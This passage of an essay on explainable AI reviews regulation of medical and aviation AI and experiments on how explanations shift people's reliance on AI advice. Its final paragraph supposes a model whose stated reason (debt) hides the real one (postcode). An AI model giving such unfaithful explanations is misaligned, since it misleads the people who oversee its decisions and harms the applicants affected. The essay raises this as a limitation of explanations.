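Trials are less informative about rare cases because they include so few of them. Suppose a trial of 1,000 patients includes 20 with an unusual condition, and the tool harms none of those 20. The true rate of harm in that group could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With a readable model, people can see how it handles such patients even if the trial included none, but someone still has to notice if it handles them wrongly.

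Finally, a doctor may disagree with a tool about one patient. A trial might show that the tool is right 95% of the time, but not whether this patient is among the other 5%. If the doctor knows something important about the patient, she needs to find out whether the tool took it into account. Judges have the same problem with COMPAS, which doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

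For this purpose, an explanation has to be faithful, and a readable model is far more faithful than a heat map. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions. Experiments on how doctors use advice are needed to test whether they do so in practice.

Blackman reviewed the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. That distinction is sensible for now, provided the doctor has enough time and information to overrule the tool.

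### What device regulators ask for

AI devices also differ from drugs in that companies keep updating their software, whereas aspirin is the same substance after a trial as before it. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) final guidance on planned changes to devices that use AI, a maker can submit a plan for future changes along with its device. Once the FDA has authorised the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The version a hospital uses may therefore differ from the one in the original trial.

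Most of what the FDA asks makers to disclose concerns the device as a whole. In January 2025, it published broader draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, with an example of a *model card*, a short standard summary of a model. In the draft, the FDA recommends that makers submit evidence of performance and plans for managing risk. It also encourages clear labels that explain what the AI does and its limits, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A doctor could learn from such a label how well the device did in tests, but would not normally learn why it rated a particular patient as low risk.

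These recommendations are not binding, and the document was still a draft in May 2026, as Chen (2026) notes in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, below its main priorities.

European law goes further in its written requirements. From August 2028, the AI Act's duty to make high-risk systems interpretable will also cover AI built into products with their own safety laws, a group that included many medical devices when the EU adopted the Act. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already covers the training of users. Cinà and colleagues consider good training the best protection against people misreading explanations.

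### What pilots, developers and investigators need

Explainability is one of the main elements of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) new framework for AI. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it had drafted in response to the AI Act. The specifications are meant to prepare for AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that it classifies systems by how much authority they have, and that a second proposal will connect the framework to existing aviation rules.

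EASA's earlier concept paper divides explainability into *operational* explainability, for the people using a system during a flight, and *development and post-ops* explainability, for those who build the system and those who examine it afterwards. Electronics Era's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Safety Critical Systems* describes a similar division between the end user and the developer.

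When a system advises a crew to divert to another airport, the pilots may have only a few seconds to consider the advice. They need one or two decisive reasons, such as that the fuel will not last through the expected delay. A full account of the network's calculations would be useless to them. A developer has months, and needs to know which inputs make the system recommend a diversion, including on flights where it shouldn't. An accident investigator needs far more detail than the pilots, including what information the system had at each moment and what it displayed to the crew.

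In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". A pilot who doesn't know why a system recommends a diversion can reject the advice, but has no good basis for deciding whether to. EASA's slides on the proposal list overreliance under human factors rather than under explainability. That makes sense, because an explanation that helps a pilot understand a system may not stop the pilot from trusting it too much.

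### A record instead of an explanation

Aircraft already carry flight recorders, which help investigators find the cause of a crash but do not explain it. A recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls. Investigators compare these with the wreckage and with what they know about the aircraft, and work out the cause themselves.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants something similar for AI. In *AI, Explain Yourself*, a 2018 article in Communications of the ACM, he argues that deciding who is liable for a failure requires a detailed audit trail. A regulator could use it to analyse what went wrong, impose penalties and require changes. The article also warns that companies facing legal claims will be tempted to offer explanations that sound good. A record is harder to slant if the system makes it automatically, before anyone knows that something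 will go wrong.

For a medical AI system, such a record should include the patient's data, the output, and what the doctor saw and did. It also has to identify the exact version of the model, especially now that makers can change devices without a new application. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, defines accountability partly as the degree to which people can trace every decision to a specific version.

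Investigators who have the right version of a system and the original data can rerun a decision and change one fact at a time, as Debrief did with its simulated pilots. Suppose a hospital had used one of the pneumonia networks, and a patient with asthma had died at home. Investigators could enter the same patient without asthma. If the predicted risk went up, they would have found the dangerous rule that asthma lowers risk, without being able to read the network. To find out where the rule came from, they would still have to ask doctors, because the data listed patients' conditions and test results but not their treatment.

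Someone also has to look for failures. Everyone notices a plane crash, but about one in ten of the pneumonia patients died anyway, so one more death would not have stood out. A hospital would have to check its records regularly, for example by comparing how many patients with each condition died at home with how many deaths the model had predicted. That might have revealed the problem after a number of deaths, whereas the researchers found it by reading the asthma rule, before the networks were used to treat anyone.

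## How explanations change people's reliance on AI advice

Experiments have often found that explanations make people accept more AI advice, both right and wrong. Many people hope that explanations will instead help users notice errors. A doctor who notices that an AI tool is wrong can protect her patient straight away, without waiting for someone to find a pattern of deaths in the hospital's records.

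### Why more trust is not the aim

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automatic navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automatic controllers that could have helped them. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See use both cases to argue that designers should aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

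Some researchers treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. The two can differ, for example when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on. An experiment that measures only how much people say they trust a system therefore can't establish what they will do with its advice.

Trust also has to vary from case to case. Suppose a credit-scoring system is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 50% of self-employed ones, and two-thirds of applicants are salaried. Overall, it is right 80% of the time. A loan officer who always expects 80% accuracy has the right amount of trust on average, but she trusts the system far too much on self-employed applicants, for whom it is no more accurate than a coin toss. In Lee and See's terms, her trust is well *calibrated* overall but lacks *specificity*.

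An explanation could help people decide when to rely on an AI's advice. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right only half the time, so it looks worthless. If an explanation shows that the model is usually right about certain kinds of cases, people can use it for those and ignore it for the rest.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that even unwarranted trust can be appropriate. For example, an officer might trust an excellent system because its screen looks polished. Her trust will serve her well as long as the system stays excellent.

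Lee and See describe research in which pilots were more likely to follow a system's advice blindly if it came with detailed pictures. Explanations also add detail, so they may make advice more persuasive regardless of their content.

### A loan officer and 100 applications

Suppose a loan officer has to approve or refuse 100 applications, and an AI gives her the right advice on 80 of them. Because there are only two options, she also decides correctly when she rejects wrong advice. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With explanations, she accepts 95% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice.

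| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (out of 20) | 10 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 78 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 18 |

If *a* is the share of right advice she accepts and *b* the share of wrong advice she accepts, then

correct decisions = 80a + 20(1 − b)

The explanations raised the officer's accuracy only because most of the AI's advice was right, so accepting more of all of it helped. She now accepts 18 of the AI's mistakes instead of 10, and she has become worse at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between *a* and *b* has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 5. The bank would have got 80 cases right by following the AI every time. A study that measured only accuracy would still count these explanations as a success.

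There is four times as much right advice as wrong advice, so to do better than the AI, she would have to reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right advice. If explanations had led her to accept 95% of the right advice but still 50% of the wrong advice, she would have made 86 correct decisions.

Whether explanations help also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With explanations, she rejects 12 fewer pieces of right advice but accepts 8 more pieces of wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the explanations do more harm than good. This may well be the case, because an AI tends to repeat its mistakes, and every officer who follows it may wrongly refuse the same kind of applicant.

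A study can't detect this problem if it includes only cases in which the AI's advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations but has this limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. A study of the loan officer with the same limitation would find that her accuracy rose from 80% to 95%.

### When people and the AI are equally good

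Early studies often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one study, people working alone recognised deceptive reviews 51.1% of the time and the AI 87.0%. Together they reached 74.6%, which was still worse than the AI alone. With a gap that large, almost anything that made people accept more of the AI's advice would have raised their accuracy.

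Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 participants were given three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from an American law school entrance test. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model that is very weak by current standards. It got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right.

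Each participant judged 50 reviews or answered 20 questions, with a bonus for accuracy. One group saw the AI's advice and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's judgement. No program could write good enough explanations for the logic questions, so one of the researchers wrote them, in at most two sentences each. When the AI chose a wrong answer, the researcher wrote an argument for that answer.

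On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% with the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when highlighted words were added as an explanation. On all three tasks, people and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations never added a significant improvement.

The averages hid opposite effects on the beer reviews and logic questions, where explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people did 5% better on the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot those mistakes. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right, so they may have learned to ignore the AI.

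The researchers also tried a more cautious design, in which the AI showed the reasons for its second choice as well when it was unsure. People then agreed with it less often in those instances, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. A person who suspects that the advice is wrong still has to find the right answer, and the logic questions had three other options.

People's opinions of the AI were a poor measure of how much it helped them. On the beer reviews, 70% found it helpful when it used this cautious design with highlights chosen by a person, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but their decisions were not significantly better.

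### Doctors and a biased model

Beer reviews matter much less than diagnoses, and the participants were not experts. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or some combination.

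Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with advice from a reasonably accurate model, and three with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heat maps showing what had influenced the model. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that model's heat maps highlighted features related to age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

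Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. These are the changes from that level, in percentage points:

| Model | Advice only | Advice and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat or done a little harm. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased models.

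Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the flaws obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. The heat maps correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. A clinician who understood them could have ignored the advice and done about as well as before. Instead, clinicians got worse, mainly at ruling out diseases the patients didn't have.

The trial was an online survey of younger-than-average participants, it tested image models from before 2023, and other specialists might have understood the heat maps better. But experts in another study gained just as little from a similar kind of explanation. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also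 saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant.

### Finding the way out of a maze

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from the maze-solving experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022). The paper starts from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain. A person can accept the advice, solve the problem alone or use the explanation to check the answer. If checking with the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, the explanation gives people no new reason to check.

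In the experiments, participants had to find the way out of mazes of three sizes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which led out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake. The researchers measured how often participants accepted wrong suggestions.

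In the first experiment, with 340 people, highlighted routes made no clear difference in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). People could easily check the small ones without help. In large mazes (50 by 50), which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the routes accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall.

In a second experiment, people received the same routes in words, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace them through the maze themselves. These explanations did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. In a third, the highlighting changed colour after the route crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion, though the group had only 15 people.

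People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions in large mazes when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer than when they earned one cent. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, someone who would otherwise accept its answer can expect to gain at most 10 cents per maze from checking at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower rate. It is reasonable not to search a large maze for 0.2 cents.

This raises a doubt about experiments with online workers, who may have less reason than a doctor to check the AI's advice. Having less reason to check doesn't fully explain the clinical trial's results, because its participants were clinicians, though no real patients depended on their answers.

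The researchers also expected explanations to have less effect on people who enjoy hard thinking, but they found no clear evidence of this in the large mazes. A University of Cagliari research group likewise reports in CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025) that personality may matter less than expected in complex decisions.

### The pooled evidence

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. All of them measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The average effects are again given as *g*, in units of the typical spread of scores:

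| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but the results would have been better if each task had been left to either the person or the AI, whichever was better at it. The loan officer's results fit this pattern if she would have got fewer than 74 cases right on her own.

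The last two rows suggest that people have to be good at a task to judge advice about it. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. They identified birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, apparently because they knew enough about birds to tell when to overrule it.

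Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference across these experiments. This evidence is limited, because the experiments differed in many other ways and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few of them to test whether explanations work only in combination with something else. They still suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

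Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, more directly compared AI advice with and without explanations. In studies with 7,706 participants, people given explanations did only slightly better than those given the advice alone. The benefits were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true improvement may be even smaller. The effects of attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples did not differ significantly. The Cagliari group suggests that combining several kinds of explanation may work better than using one.

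Explanations seem to affect trust more clearly than performance. People tend to report somewhat more trust in AI systems that explain themselves, though the correlation is only moderate and studies of clinicians have produced mixed results. Higher trust alone isn't evidence of a benefit. Jacovi and Miller's test is to make the system worse and see whether trust falls. Few studies of explanations apply it, but the clinical trial came close by giving the same clinicians both good and bad models. Their accuracy fell sharply with the bad ones.

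### Fluent explanations from language models

Most of these experiments used small classifiers or simulated advice. Language models explain their answers in fluent sentences, much like the written arguments that led people to accept wrong answers to the logic questions.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read language models' answers to questions, with explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the accuracy of the models' usual answers. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

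Sunnie Kim and colleagues measured reliance directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. But participants relied less on wrong answers if the model also gave sources, or if its explanation contradicted itself.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these experiments, but that doesn't make the user's job easier. If the AI is right in 98 of 100 cases, the loan officer can improve on it only if she rejects wrong advice at more than 49 times the rate at which she rejects right advice. Even if she catches both mistakes, she can reject only one piece of right advice and still do better than the AI. An explanation that makes her suspicious now and then, without helping her tell wrong advice from right, will lower her accuracy.

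### Explanations that people can check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who worked on the experiments with beer reviews and logic questions, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. This fits most of the results. A highlighted route makes it much easier to check an exit from a large maze, and a source lets a reader look up a claim, but a longer explanation may give the reader nothing more to check.

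Written arguments did so badly partly because a skilled writer can make a good case for a wrong answer to a logic question. In a maze, by contrast, a route to the wrong exit has to pass through a wall. An explanation helps people check an answer only if wrong answers leave a flaw in it that they can find. Computer-checked proofs are the extreme case, because a false theorem can't have a valid proof.

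For many decisions, there is much less to check. If an explanation states that a missed payment lowered an applicant's score, the loan officer can confirm this in the records, but nobody will know for years whether the applicant will fail to repay the loan. The explanation may still help her correct a wrong address or a payment that the bank recorded twice.

The clinical trial fits less well. A heat map over the bones doesn't verify whether the patient has pneumonia, but it did give clinicians a good reason to ignore the advice, and most of the damage still remained. Jabbour attributes this to clinicians having to understand both the heat map and what it is meant to communicate. One remedy may be to mark errors instead of leaving people to find them, as in the maze experiment in which the route changed colour. A system could similarly warn doctors when a heat map falls outside the lungs,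 though the trial did not test this.

The book review results are also hard to explain by people checking the AI's explanations. Highlighting a few words adds little to a review that anyone can read, yet people who saw the highlights did better when the AI was wrong. If they had learned to distrust the AI from the feedback after each review, they were judging it by its record rather than by checking its explanations.

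Knowing where a system has been reliable can help people decide when to rely on it, even if they can't check a particular answer. Lee and See describe air traffic controllers whose trust became more appropriate after they learned in which situations their decision aids were reliable. Confidence scores could help in a similar way by showing people which answers to check, if the system is right about as often as its scores suggest. The evidence for this is mixed. Bansal and colleagues showed the score to everyone who received advice, so they could not measure its effect separately. In the pooled experiments, showing a confidence score made no significant difference.

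Reliance can therefore improve without verification, and a checkable explanation isn't always enough to improve it. The explanation has to make checking easier, which it did not do in the small mazes. The user also needs to know enough to recognise a flaw and have some reason to look for one.

The mazes were also an unusually favourable test of explanations, because the researchers designed every wrong explanation to reveal its mistake. A language model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. If a bank's model refused an applicant because of her postcode but gave her debt as the reason, the loan officer could check the debt, find the figure correct, and sign the refusal with more confidence.
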